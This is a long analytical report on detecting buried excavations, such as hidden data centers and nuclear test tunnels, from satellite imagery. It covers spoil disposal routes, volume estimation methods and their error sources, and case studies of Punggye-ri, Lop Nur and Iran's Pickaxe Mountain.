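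Access roads can be as clear a sign of excavation as the spoil heap. *About the Exploratory Works*, a page on the first phase of Snowy 2.0, lists up to 750,000 cubic metres of excavated rock. To reach the area, the builders planned to upgrade 26 kilometres of road and build 2 kilometres of new road and two barge ramps.

In steep country, a side valley may be the only place with enough room for the rock. At Sedrun, where shafts led down to the middle of the Gotthard tunnel, the builders filled a small valley near the village and created a platform for housing. During this kind of filling, images show a flat surface advancing across the valley and a diverted stream. The finished platform looks ordinary, especially once it is built on, but older maps and images still show the valley.

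### Old pits

An existing pit can hide a heap of excavated rock almost completely. In South Dakota, the builders of the DUNE caverns sent their rock to the Open Cut, a disused gold-mining pit about 366 metres deep. In *Rock transportation system is ready for excavation of DUNE caverns*, Fermilab expected 800,000 tons of rock to fill less than 1% of the pit. At that ratio, the rock from the 150 MW site would fill at most about 2%, and the rock from the 1,000 MW site about 13%.

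Rock that fills even 1% of a pit's volume can noticeably raise the floor, because pits narrow towards the bottom. In a perfect cone 366 metres deep, it would fill the lowest 79 metres. Real pits have wider floors, so the rise would be smaller, but probably still several metres or more. A surface model (a map of ground heights) could show the rise unless the pit is full of water.

Two conveyor belts carried the rock 1,280 metres from the crusher to a pit called the Open Cut. About 60% of the route was underground. The rest crossed a highway on an enclosed steel bridge and ended in an arm extending over the pit. Kiewit, one of the contractors, describes cutting a new road up a wooded hillside to build the conveyor. Sanford Lab's *Crews install LBNF conveyor system above US-85* calls the conveyor the "most visible" milestone of the preparatory work.

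On 30 March 2022 the crew ran the conveyor in winds above the 15-mile-per-hour limit, and a mixture of dust and binding agent settled visibly on the snow in a nearby park, according to Fermilab's *DUNE at LBNF*.

From the Gotthard tunnel's southern portal at Bodio, a conveyor belt carried rock through its own 3-kilometre tunnel to the next valley, into a pit left by motorway construction in the 1980s. An observer looking only at Bodio would have underestimated the amount of spoil. But digging the conveyor tunnel also produced spoil. With a cross-section of 12 square metres, it would have yielded about 38,000 cubic metres of rock, measured in place, as much as excavating the whole 10 MW site. Such a tunnel makes sense only for a large excavation, and the rock still emerges at the other end.

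### Lakes and coasts

The Gotthard builders tipped about 2.5 million tonnes of rock from barges into Lake Uri, where gravel extraction had left channels 50 metres deep. A second Gotthard road tunnel, now under construction, will add 3.5 million tonnes to create shallow water for wildlife, according to Implenia's *Sustainable use of excavated material at the Gotthard*. Both amounts exceed the 1.5 million tonnes from the 150 MW site. The builders of a data center beside a deep lake could therefore dump all their rock in the water and leave no heap.

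During the work, satellites could image the barges, their loading site and, at times, a plume of muddy water. Afterwards, the evidence depends on the water's depth. In shallow water, the rock may form new land, as it did in Lake Uri, which now has small islands. In a reservoir, rock may reappear when the water level falls. Snowy Hydro's *Talbingo Rock Platform Management Plan* (2026) includes the approval of a trial to place tunnel rock below the reservoir's full supply level, the highest level in normal operation. In deep water, an observer would need a sonar survey to find the rock, which a state hiding a data center is unlikely to allow.

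Land reclamation on a coast is much easier to notice. London's Crossrail, a railway with 42 kilometres of tunnels under the city, produced over 7 million tonnes of excavated material. About 3.2 million tonnes went to Wallasea Island in Essex between August 2012 and April 2015, according to Landers (2022). Ships carried it about 120 kilometres to a new nature reserve. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Wallasea Island Wild Coast Project* reports 1,500 return voyages, or about 2,000 tonnes each. The 150 MW site would need about 730 such voyages.

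Shipping on this scale requires construction of its own. *Excavated Materials Story* (Mellings and Limna, 2017) describes a 180-metre jetty and an 800-metre conveyor on the island, built between January 2011 and August 2012. Heaps also formed along the route. Tunnelling and station sites generally had room for about three days' production, but the transfer site at Northfleet could store a year's worth. When sticky clay blocked the conveyor on the island, shipments from Northfleet stopped and the storage space there began to fill up. Moving spoil away from a portal can create a second heap at a railway siding or harbour, particularly when something breaks down.

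Hard rock would be easier to ship than Crossrail's clay. Some of the clay and sand was so wet that it could have shifted in a ship's hold, according to *The transport and beneficial re-use of Crossrail excavated material* (Davis and Mellings, 2015). Mainly because of such problems, Wallasea received much less than the planned 4.6 million tonnes.

### Concrete and embankments

Spoil can also become a building material. At the Gotthard, about 22% of it went back into the tunnels as aggregate, the sand and stones in concrete. More than half left by train for other users, who turned it into aggregate or used it for road and railway embankments, among other things. Another 24% went to disposal sites.

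Only some excavated rock is good enough for concrete. AlpTransit Gotthard's *Projektkennzahlen Rohbau Gotthard-Basistunnel* (2009) classes 36% of the material from the tunnel as suitable and almost all the rest as fill. The boring machines cut flat, sharp-edged chips, which weaken concrete, so the builders developed a machine to tumble the crushed pieces until they were rounder.

A data center could use little of its own rock as concrete aggregate. With 10 centimetres of sprayed concrete on the walls and roof and a floor 30 centimetres thick, the ten halls of the 150 MW site would need about 22,000 cubic metres of concrete. The aggregate for that concrete would take roughly 3% of the spoil. The Gotthard figure is much higher because a railway tunnel has a thick lining along its whole length.

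The operator would need outside buyers for the rest. Crushers, cones of sorted gravel and loaded wagons would then be visible near the portal. At 1,000 tonnes per train, the rock would fill about 1,460 trains, or two or three a day for 600 days. A working quarry would make this traffic look normal, but an observer could compare the amount of rock shipped with the growth of the quarry's pit. If the quarry ships far more rock than the pit has lost, some of it must come from elsewhere.

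Selling rock quickly is also difficult. Inniger, in *MBW aus Sicht Projektverfasser*, describes a Swiss road bypass at Le Locle, where securing one portal meant removing about 780,000 tonnes of rock, around 50 times the previous annual production. He concludes that reusing so much in a short time costs money, even though the material has value. The 150 MW site would produce nearly twice as much rock.

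### What distance costs

Crossrail's contractors often chose disposal sites by price or distance, even though their contracts called for useful destinations. Money would be less of an obstacle for a secret data center. At an assumed 15 US cents per tonne-kilometre, trucking all the rock from the 150 MW site to a location 50 kilometres away would cost about $11 million, while the data center itself would cost $5.7 billion at the Omaha site's price per MW.

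Traffic is a stronger constraint. If the heap is 2 kilometres from the portal, a truck might complete a round trip in half an hour, including loading and tipping, and make 20 trips in a ten-hour shift. Five trucks could remove 90 loads a day. If the heap is 50 kilometres away and the trucks average 40 kilometres an hour, each round trip takes about three hours, and the operator needs 30 trucks to move the same 90 loads. About 25 of them would be on the road at any moment during the shift, one for every 2 kilometres. A single sharp image of the whole road would show most of them.

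Hauling the rock on public roads would take even more trips, because the loads would be lighter. According to the Institution of Civil Engineers, shipping 3 million tonnes to Wallasea avoided 150,000 lorry journeys, which implies 20 tonnes per lorry. A load of 15 cubic metres of loose hard rock weighs about 27 tonnes, so reducing loads to 20 tonnes would raise the 150 MW site's total from 54,000 trips to 73,000.

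Conveyors and railways can replace trucks but require fixed installations. The Gotthard project had about 70 kilometres of conveyor belts, and its builders used no trucks for disposal because the tunnel's political approval required them to protect the narrow valleys. A state digging in a remote valley has no such reason to send its rock far away, so doing so would need an explanation.

### When a missing heap is informative

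The absence of a heap is good evidence against a large excavation in an isolated valley with no pit, lake or railway nearby, provided that the images go back far enough. If an analyst expects nine out of ten digs for a 150 MW data center in such a place to leave a visible heap, finding none should reduce the odds of a dig to a tenth of what they were. Near a deep lake or a mining district, the analyst might expect a heap in only half the cases, so finding none would halve the odds.

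The absence of a spoil heap is little evidence against a 10 MW buried data center, wherever it is built. The builder could use the 54,000 cubic metres of spoil to level the yard in front of the portal and build the access road. On a steep slope, a half-hectare yard might need several metres of fill, and 5 kilometres of road 6 metres wide and half a metre thick would take another 15,000 cubic metres. An observer would see a yard and a road, which many small projects need.

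When an observer already has evidence of digging, such as a ventilation fan that stayed at a portal for 18 months, a small or missing heap may mean that crews hauled the rock away. It may also mean that they dug less than the fan suggests, because crews can spend months on support or repairs without removing much rock. The observer would need to follow the roads and railways to the nearest pits, quarries and shores before deciding between these explanations.

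### How the traces fade

Muddy water usually clears within days or weeks after tipping ends, and rain or snow soon removes or covers dust. Conveyors and crushers leave when the work ends, though their foundations and access roads often stay. The spoil heap lasts much longer. At Snowy 2.0, the main works began in October 2020 and the builders had not finished any spoil area by January 2025, so bare rock was still visible after more than four years.

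Bulldozers can regrade a heap within months, flattening its top, softening its sides and blending it into the slope. But spreading the rock more thinly takes more ground. At a depth of one metre, the spoil from the 150 MW site would cover 81 hectares instead of 8, and all of that ground would be disturbed while the work lasted.

Plants then hide the pale colour, at a speed that depends mainly on soil and rain. RSPB's *Muddy marvellous* describes Wallasea as a "moonscape" that became a wetland reserve in about ten years. Clay and regular tides made conditions there favourable. Blasted granite holds little water and contains almost no soil, so a bare heap of it in a dry country may stay pale for decades.

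Topsoil speeds up plant regrowth considerably, and in a wet climate grass could cover the spoil within one or two growing seasons. Spreading a layer 30 centimetres thick over 8 hectares takes about 24,000 cubic metres of soil, or 1,600 truckloads. The operator has to strip and store that soil before tipping begins, or bring it from elsewhere, and either option leaves bare ground. In a forest, the new grass would stand out until trees had grown.

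Rock that contains sulphides can leave traces even after plants have covered it. It can form acid when air and water reach it, and the drainage may stain streams orange. During the same six months, the Snowy 2.0 builders identified 10,100 cubic metres of potentially acid-forming rock and planned to neutralise it by blending it with about 18,800 cubic metres of other rock. Inspectors on the ground could also look for tunnel debris in the spoil. Some of Crossrail's spoil contained fragments of fibre-reinforced sprayed concrete, which an ordinary quarry would not produce.

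Even under grass, a flattened spoil heap several metres thick shows up when an analyst compares a recent surface model with one made before the digging. Sentinel-2 has photographed most of the world's land regularly since 2015, so its older images may also show the heap as a growing pale patch before grass covered it.

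## How is tunnel length estimated from spoil heaps?

An observer who knows the size of a spoil heap can work back to the tunnel it came from. Dividing the heap's volume by the bulking factor gives the volume in place, and dividing that by the tunnel's cross-section gives the length:

*tunnel length = heap volume ÷ (bulking factor × cross-section)*

Take a heap of 540,000 cubic metres. With a bulking factor of 1.5, it came from 360,000 cubic metres of solid rock. That corresponds to 7.5 kilometres of tunnel 8 metres wide and 6 metres high, with a cross-section of 48 square metres, or to 1.8 kilometres of hall with a cross-section of 200. (The 540,000 cubic metres here are loose rock. The 150 MW site has the same volume in place, so its heap would be half as big again.)

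The arithmetic is simple, but the observer has to measure the heap from orbit and usually has to guess the cross-section.

### Volume from the outline

Loose material poured onto one spot forms a cone, and its sides settle at the angle of repose, the steepest slope at which the material stays put. The width of the cone therefore determines its height. For a base radius *b* and an angle of repose *θ*:

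*height = b × tan θ*

*volume = (π ÷ 3) × b³ × tan θ*

Broken rock typically settles at a slope of 35 to 40 degrees. At 37 degrees, a cone 50 metres across is 19 metres high and holds about 12,300 cubic metres. At a fixed slope, volume grows with the cube of the width, so overestimating the width by 5% raises the volume estimate by 16%. Assuming 40 degrees instead of 37 adds 2 metres to the height and 11% to the volume.

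Ratha, Koirala and Ellingsen (2025), in *Geometric Shape Modelling and Volume Estimation of Dry Bulk Cargo Piles*, extended the formula to the long ridges and flat-topped piles that form when an unloading crane moves sideways. They tested it on one satellite image, with 0.5-metre pixels, of four piles of silica sand at the port of Albany in Australia. They estimated a total of 42,000 tonnes and reported an accuracy of 95%, because the operator says the site can store about 40,000 tonnes. But that figure is the site's capacity, and nobody measured how much sand was there that day. If the site was 90% full, the estimate was 17% too high.

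Koirala, Ellingsen and Woldaregay (2025), in *Validation of Dry Bulk Pile Volume Estimation Algorithm*, reanalysed the same image with the same angle and density, but let software trace most of the outlines, and got a total of 45,500 tonnes. The estimate for the smallest pile rose from 4,200 to 5,700 tonnes, more than a third. Errors in single piles partly cancel in a total, but they can't if a tunnel has only one heap.

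The laboratory tests are better evidence because the researchers knew the true volumes. They poured playground sand into cones and ridges, removed some of it from the base of certain piles, and photographed the results from 8.4 metres above. They then reduced the photographs' resolution to imitate satellite images. Errors stayed below 20% at the equivalent of 3-metre pixels and below 30% at 10 metres. The partly removed piles gave no worse results than the complete ones.

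These were regular piles on a flat white sheet, but spoil rarely looks like that. Bulldozers flatten most large heaps, while the software of Koirala and colleagues calculates volume as if a pile kept rising towards its middle. For a round heap covering 8 hectares, it would give a peak 120 metres high and a volume of 3.2 million cubic metres. If the heap is really 10 metres deep, that estimate is four times the real volume. The formula of Ratha and colleagues works for a flat-topped heap, but only if the analyst can see where the slope meets the top.

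An error in the assumed face angle affects the volume estimate more when the heap is on a hillside. Suppose trucks tip rock over the edge of a yard onto a 30-degree slope, forming a thin wedge with a face of 37 degrees. For the same outline, assuming a face of 40 degrees instead adds a third to the volume, three times the error on flat ground.

### Subtracting one surface from another

Surface models let an analyst measure a heap's volume without assuming its shape. When a satellite photographs a heap from two angles, high points shift relative to low ones between the images, and software converts the shift into heights. The analyst subtracts a model made before the digging from one made afterwards, multiplies each cell's change in height by its area and adds up the results.

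*Automatic Stockpile Volume Monitoring using Multi-view Stereo from SkySat Imagery* (Marí, de Franchis and colleagues, 2021) tested the stereo method on a coal terminal at Richards Bay in South Africa, using images from 43 days between January and July 2020. The satellite's recorded viewing angles were slightly wrong, so overlapping models of the same ground differed by a few metres. Correcting the angles reduced the difference to tens of centimetres.

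Marí and colleagues' results were typically within 0.3 million tonnes of the terminal's own records. At the density they fitted, that is about 290,000 cubic metres, more than half the volume of the 540,000-cubic-metre heap in the example. But the storage area covers 1.6 square kilometres, so the average error in height was about 18 centimetres. The same height error over the example heap, which covers 5.4 hectares at an average depth of 10 metres, would be about 10,000 cubic metres, or 2% of its volume. The test is not fully independent, because they chose the conversion from volume to weight to fit the terminal's records. It shows that satellites can track how a stockpile grows and shrinks, but it is weaker evidence that any single volume is accurate.

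The terminal is also flat, so Marí and colleagues could treat the ground under the coal as a level plane. In mountains, the two models must line up very precisely. *Deep Learning for Satellite-Based Mountain Hazard Screening* (2026), a study of a rock and ice avalanche in the Indian Himalaya, warns that small sideways offsets appear as large vertical errors on steep ground. On a 30-degree slope, a 3-metre shift changes the apparent height by 1.7 metres. If the whole heap lies on such a slope, its volume will be wrong by 17%.

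Analysts usually estimate the remaining noise from nearby ground that has not changed. The Himalayan study uses only flat ground, which could understate the error for a heap on a hillside. It also assumes that height errors are correlated over 100 metres. A 5.4-hectare heap would then contain only about five independent measurements, however many pixels cover it, so averaging removes less noise than it would if every pixel were independent.

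If nobody has a model of the earlier ground, the analyst has to reconstruct it. *Volumetric Measure Using Geotechnology* (2019), a guide from the software company Hexagon, describes placing points by hand on the ground around a spoil heap and fitting a surface through them. This works well on a plain, but if the spoil fills a ravine, a flat surface fitted to the two banks would lie close to the top of the spoil, and the calculation would miss most of the rock.

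### Shading and radar

A third method, called shape-from-shading, needs only one image. Slopes that face the sun look brighter than slopes that face away, so software can infer the steepness of each part of a heap from its brightness and then reconstruct the heap's shape. Analysts have used this method to measure coal piles. Koirala and colleagues describe it as less accurate than drone surveys but useful for monitoring a whole stockpile.

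The technique works best on material with uniform colour and texture, such as coal. In a spoil heap, the paler colour of fresh rock could cause the software to calculate the wrong slope.

Researchers have also applied the technique to radar images, but Ratha and colleagues note that this test produced a large bias in the volume. One reason may be that radar measures distance from the satellite, so the top of a steep heap can appear shifted towards the satellite and overlap with its base. A pair of surface models is the most useful product for estimating volume, while a single radar image is better for checking whether a heap has changed.

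### Which uncertainty matters most?

Suppose the heap in the example covers 5.4 hectares and has an average depth of 10 metres, plus or minus 1.5 metres because the original ground level is only roughly known. The bulking factor could be between 1.3 for settled rock and 1.7 for fresh rock. The observer has estimated the tunnel's width and height from its portal, and each estimate could be off by a metre. The table varies one term at a time.

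| Term | Central value | Range | Tunnel length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth of heap | 10 m | 8.5 to 11.5 m | 6.4 to 8.6 km |
| Bulking factor | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 6.6 to 8.7 km |
| Cross-section | 48 m² | 35 to 63 m² | 5.7 to 10.3 km |
| All three, if independent | | | 5.3 to 10.9 km |
| All three at their extremes | | | 4.3 to 13.6 km |

The tunnel's cross-section is the largest source of uncertainty in the length estimate. Knowing the exact depth of the heap would narrow the combined range only to between 5.6 and 10.6 kilometres, while knowing the exact cross-section would narrow it to between 6.1 and 9.2 kilometres. A good view of the portal is therefore more useful than a better satellite image of the heap.

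Even a perfect measurement of the portal does not show how large the halls behind it are. If all the rock came from halls with a cross-section of 200 square metres, the length would be 1.8 kilometres, far outside the range for the tunnel. The rock could also have come from any mixture of tunnel and halls.

Tunnel length matters less for a data center than for a railway or a weapons test, because the electrical load that a site can hold depends mainly on its volume. The observer can therefore stop after dividing the heap's volume by the bulking factor, without estimating the tunnel's cross-section. For this heap, that gives 360,000 cubic metres in place, with a range of about 290,000 to 440,000. At the central estimate of 3,600 cubic metres per MW, that is enough for 100 MW.

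### When the heap contains the wrong rock

More measurements reduce random errors, but they cannot correct for rock that never reached the heap or came from somewhere else. Analysts have met most of these problems at Punggye-ri, the site in north-eastern North Korea of the country's six underground nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It has four tunnel systems, which outside analysts call the North, South, East and West Portals.

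Digging at Punggye-ri began before detailed commercial images existed. CSIS, an American think tank, found only logging trails in a spy satellite image from October 1984. An image from September 1987 showed a large spoil heap but was too coarse to show buildings. An analyst therefore has little information about the ground under the oldest spoil. In the worked example, a one-metre error in the height of the earlier ground changes the volume by 10%. Comparing two recent surface models avoids this error, but only measures rock dug out between the two dates.

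Spoil heaps can also lose rock. 38 North, a website that analyses satellite images of North Korea, reports in *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2017) that a flood in July 2013 washed away most of the heap at the South Portal. An observer who first measured that heap in August would have greatly underestimated the tunnel's length. In May 2022, crews spread rock from a new entrance over the access roads. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022) suggests that the crews wanted to make the roads more durable, but predicts that future estimates of tunnel length will be less precise as a result.

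Other heaps contain imported material. When a pile at Punggye-ri grew in early 2012, South Korean intelligence reportedly judged that the dirt at the tunnel entrance came from other areas. *Commercial Satellite Imagery of North Korean Nuclear Test Site Shows Growth*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, confirmed that a pile had grown but did not treat this as proof of a coming test. The same pile had grown in 2010, and no test had followed.

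Colour can help distinguish tunnel rock from other material. 38 North's *New Tunneling Activity at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2013) identified a new heap as rock from inside the mountain because it was light grey, while the soil around it was brown. Fresh snow gives an even clearer background, and any rock on top of it must have arrived after the snowfall. Colour is less useful where the builder has cut a yard into bare rock of the same kind.

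Building the yard can bias the estimate in either direction. If the builder uses 20,000 cubic metres of spoil to level the yard, an observer who measures only the heap will underestimate the length of an 8-by-6-metre tunnel by about 280 metres. If the builder instead cuts the yard out of the hillside and tips that material onto the heap, the observer will overestimate the length.

Work inside the mountain can also distort the estimate. Excavating 100 metres of hall with a cross-section of 200 square metres produces as much rock as about 420 metres of the tunnel, so an observer who sees the heap growing may conclude that the tunnel is getting longer. The builder could also pack rock into disused side tunnels, and the heap would then stop growing while the digging continued.

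### Estimates for Punggye-ri

38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2013) is the clearest published example of the calculation. It covers a new tunnel at the West Portal, which analysts later renamed the North Portal. The analysts estimated that the spoil heap there held 2,000 cubic metres in December 2013, and inferred a tunnel 500 metres long, 2 metres wide and 2 metres high. Judging by the two earlier tunnels in the area, they considered the tunnel half finished.

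Dividing 2,000 by 4 gives exactly 500, so the analysts did not allow for bulking. With a bulking factor of 1.5, the tunnel would have been about 330 metres long. The analysts acknowledged that estimates from satellite images alone are "often imprecise" and thought the tunnel could be slightly wider. Because the tunnel is so small, enlarging it to 2.5 by 2.5 metres would reduce the estimate from about 330 metres to 210, using the same bulking factor.

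A year earlier, 38 North's *Preparations for a Possible Third Nuclear Test Continue; Complications from Water Buildup?* (2012) had estimated 8,000 cubic metres of spoil at the South Portal, in piles that covered 4,000 square metres. The piles averaged 2 metres deep, so an error of one metre in the estimated ground level beneath them would change the volume by half. Thin heaps are much harder to measure than thick ones, and a builder who spreads the rock widely makes the estimate less accurate even if every pile remains visible.

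The North Portal heap kept growing after 2013, and by 2017 it was shaped like a teardrop about 100 metres long and 40 metres wide. A regular ridge of that size on flat ground, with sides at 37 degrees, would contain about 24,000 cubic metres. The real heap lies on a slope and narrows at one end, so this is only a rough figure. The table applies the length formula to all three heaps, with a bulking factor of 1.5.

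| Heap | Volume | Tunnel 2 × 2 m | Tunnel 2.5 × 2.5 m | Tunnel 3 × 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tunnel, December 2013 | 2,000 m³ | 330 m | 210 m | 150 m |
| South Portal, 2012 | 8,000 m³ | 1,300 m | 850 m | 590 m |
| North Portal, 2017 (rough) | 24,000 m³ | 4,000 m | 2,600 m | 1,800 m |

In May 2018, North Korea blew up the entrances to its Punggye-ri nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists and showed them a map of the tunnels. According to 38 North's *The Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destroyed* (2018), the map showed that the West Portal tunnel was about 2,500 metres long and that the tunnels used for tests at the North Portal since 2013 totalled about 2,000 metres. Yet there was much more spoil outside the North Portal from digging since 2013 than there was outside the West Portal. 38 North concluded that North Korea might have dug more under the mountain than it admitted,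 but added that measuring spoil heaps is "not fool proof".

Comparing two heaps at the same site is more reliable than measuring either one alone, because the rock is similar and an error in the bulking factor largely cancels. But the comparison assumes that both tunnels have the same cross-section, and the larger heap could come from a wider tunnel, a longer one, or both. The rough volume for 2017 would fit the 2,000 metres on the map if the North Portal tunnel was nearly 3 metres wide and high.

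38 North's *More Potential Questions About the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destruction* (2018) gives another reason to suspect that the map omits tunnels. Video of the demolition showed landslides directly above the route on the map. The analysts argued that North Korea had probably dug a second tunnel to bypass this unstable section, which would also explain the new heap. No outside expert has been able to survey the inside. The map is a poor standard for judging the estimates because the government that drew it had reasons to leave things out. It also cannot be used to check the 500-metre estimate from 2013, because digging continued for years afterwards.

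### Depth, layout and purpose

A heap contains the same amount of rock whether the tunnel runs level, slopes down or ends in a shaft, so analysts have to combine the length with the shape of the mountain to estimate depth. 38 North's *North Korea's Next Nuclear Test* (2022) explains how analysts did this for the North Portal before the 2017 test. They estimated the tunnels' length from the spoil and used seismic records of earlier tests to determine where the tunnels led. This implied that the longest tunnel could end under the summit, with about 800 metres of rock above it.

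Even with that additional evidence, researchers disagreed about the depth. A study in *Science* put the 2017 explosion at 450 metres below the summit, give or take 100 metres. Seismometers record much less at a site without explosions, which is one reason to treat published depths cautiously, including the disputed figure for Iran's Pickaxe Mountain.

Spoil volume is also little help in working out a tunnel's layout. Shortly before the demolition, 38 North's *The Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2018) proposed that the tunnels zigzagged and ended in hooks, which would help to seal them after an explosion. It based this on a North Korean propaganda film and on American, French and Pakistani designs. Straight tunnels of the same length would have produced just as much spoil. When North Korea produced its map, the general routes matched the analysts' sketches, but the map did not show the zigzags,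 the hooks or a second entrance that the analysts had suspected at the South Portal.

Observers also need other evidence to determine a tunnel's purpose. Analysts have described new tunnels and heaps at China's Lop Nur test site without using the heaps to estimate tunnel length. In NPR's *A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site* (2021), Renny Babiarz of AllSource Analysis, the company that found one of the tunnels, said its purpose was far from clear.

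An analyst at ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, compared radar images of several Lop Nur tunnels. Two spoil heaps had sharp, bright edges, which the analyst took as a sign that workers were maintaining them, while the edges of two others were crumbling. A paved yard, objects that came and went, and a possible cable into one entrance suggested continuing work. The analyst inferred that China might resume testing, but could not tell whether it planned nuclear explosions or experiments too small to cause one.

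The United States has alleged that China carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* compared images of the northern tunnel area from March and June 2020 and found no significant change, which neither supported nor disproved the allegation. Given Lop Nur's history of nuclear testing, nuclear work is at least the first explanation to consider for tunneling there.

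## What has satellite imagery shown at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain?

Outside analysts have followed the digging at Pickaxe Mountain in central Iran for six years, almost entirely through satellite images. They can date the main stages of the work and have good evidence that crews have moved from excavating to finishing the site. They still don't know how deep the halls are or what Iran will put in them.

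Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La in Persian, is 2 kilometres south of Natanz, Iran's largest known uranium enrichment site. In July 2020 a fire, probably caused by sabotage, destroyed the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that Iran would build a larger and more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", according to an October 2025 analysis by CSIS. Digging began that autumn. Because Iran announced the project, the case tests how well observers can follow a known excavation, but not whether they can find a secret one.

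### Portals, spoil and water

The Institute for Science and International Security, the American group that also studied the spoil at Punggye-ri, has reported on the site since construction began. In *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) expected its halls to be deeper than those at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside another Iranian mountain. They also thought the complex could have much more floor space than the destroyed building. But they based this on the size of the mountain, which only shows how much room the builders had to dig.

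By October 2022 the site had four portals, two on the east side and two on the west. Albright and Burkhard (2022) found in *Iran Adds Expected Fourth Tunnel Entrance to its Natanz Tunnel Complex* that two of the three spoil heaps were still growing. One near the western portals had grown considerably since May. Some of that rock could have come from digging the newest portal, but they thought the heap's extent and colour suggested that crews were tunnelling deeper into the mountain.

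The images also showed water flowing from two of the portals, a likely reason for delay. Water had already appeared at the main eastern portal in November 2021, and Albright and Burkhard suspected an unexpected construction problem. In September 2025 water was still coming out of that portal, the only one of the four where crews had not done significant work to stabilise the entrance.

In July 2026, almost six years after digging began, the Institute judged that the complex was still not operating. That is well beyond the three to four years estimated earlier for a 150 MW data center. Water, war and the extra work of protecting the portals may all have contributed to the delay. An estimate based on normal tunnelling rates therefore shows how soon a site could be ready, but a real project can take much longer.

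### How deep are the halls?

Depth matters at Pickaxe Mountain because the largest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group, made the first depth estimate from satellite images. According to UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*, an Associated Press story, the Center's experts found four entrances, each 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall. They used the size of the spoil heaps and other satellite data to estimate that the facility was 80 to 100 metres deep. The Institute suggested it could be deeper.

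CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) argues that the volume of spoil doesn't show whether a tunnel runs level, up or down, a problem analysts also faced at Punggye-ri. But the James Martin Center did not rely on spoil alone, and the height of the ground above the portals can provide some of the missing information.

The ridge is about 145 metres above the eastern portals and 100 metres above the western ones, according to the Institute's terrain figures, reported in Business Standard's *What is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*. A level tunnel would have that much rock above it if it reached the ridge line, and less if it were shorter. If the hillside rises at 30 degrees, a level tunnel has 80 metres of rock above it after about 140 metres. A tunnel of that length with a cross-section of 48 square metres would produce only about 10,000 cubic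 metres of loose spoil. An analyst can therefore use the spoil to estimate the farthest the tunnels could reach, then use the terrain to work out how much rock would lie above them.

The slope of the tunnels is unknown. A 300-metre tunnel that slopes up or down by one metre in ten ends 30 metres higher or lower than a level one, so a hall that would be 100 metres deep at the end of a level tunnel could be anywhere from 70 to 130 metres deep. The estimate of 80 to 100 metres is plausible, but the range looks too narrow given that nobody outside Iran has published the facility's layout.

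The Institute suggested that the complex may have several levels, because the eastern and western portals differ in height by 45 metres. It also cautioned that the two pairs of portals may not lead to the same facility. If both pairs do lead to the same facility, a ramp between the two heights with a gradient of one in ten would have to be about 450 metres long. Digging it would produce about 32,000 cubic metres of loose rock, which an observer could not distinguish from the rest of the spoil.

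### Did the digging speed up in 2025?

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and other nuclear sites, but not Pickaxe Mountain. That autumn, two groups of analysts examined satellite images from the same months and disagreed about what had happened there since the strikes.

CSIS compared images from 30 June and 30 September and concluded that Iran had "stepped up" construction. Iran had built a wall around the whole site, extended one eastern and one western portal, and started covering the extensions with gravel and sand. In its 2026 analysis, CSIS made the stronger claim that excavation itself had sped up during those months.

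In *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) concluded that crews were completing the tunnels without major new excavation. They saw no expansion of the site or acceleration of work. The spoil heap near the eastern portals had changed shape, but they attributed this to crews finishing one portal and using rock to cover the extension of the other. Construction materials lay along the road and on part of the heap, where they would be in the way if trucks were still tipping large amounts of rock.

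The Institute's interpretation fits the evidence better. The wall, for example, was already under construction before the bombing. Albright and Burkhard reported in April, in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (2025), that crews were installing panels from two sides and that a gap remained in the west. They could finish the wall by September without working faster. CSIS's own radar analysis later found that most of 2025 was relatively quiet, except for the changes late in the year.

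Part of the disagreement comes from the word "construction", because a site can have more workers building walls and portals outside while less rock comes out of the tunnels. Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* reports that Joseph Rodgers, one of the CSIS analysts, said in September 2026 that construction had accelerated sharply since the June 2025 attacks. His claim about construction is easier to defend than the claim about excavation.

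CSIS counts five entrances, including one in the south with a bank of earth in front of it, while the Institute counts four. They may draw the boundaries of the complex differently, because the same wall also encloses a smaller tunnel complex from 2007.

### Six years of radar images

In September 2026 CSIS published an analysis of the site's whole history, based on images from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite. The satellite sends out pulses and records how strongly the ground reflects them. Flat, undisturbed desert looks dark in the images, while buildings, walls and graded roads look bright. The analysts compared images taken at different times to see where the surface had changed.

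They did this for five places at the site and the roads between them. They also used optical Sentinel-2 images to measure changes in the amount of bare soil. Neither satellite provides enough detail to identify equipment, so the analysts added sharper images from the commercial operators Airbus (9 July 2026) and Satellogic (9 August 2026). They distinguish three phases.

| Period | Radar | Bare soil | CSIS's interpretation |
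|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Heavy change | Large changes | Excavation and road building |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change | Less change | Consolidation, apart from some work in late 2025 |
| Since January 2026 | Stronger return near the portals and on every road | Falling | Work inside the mountain and reinforcement outside |

The third phase is the most informative because the radar return rises while the amount of bare soil decreases. During excavation, bulldozers clear new ground and trucks tip fresh rock, which changes both the radar image and the amount of bare soil. The third-phase combination means that the ground is becoming harder or busier, but machines are not exposing much more of it. CSIS lists vehicles, materials, traffic and compacted ground as possible causes of the stronger radar return.

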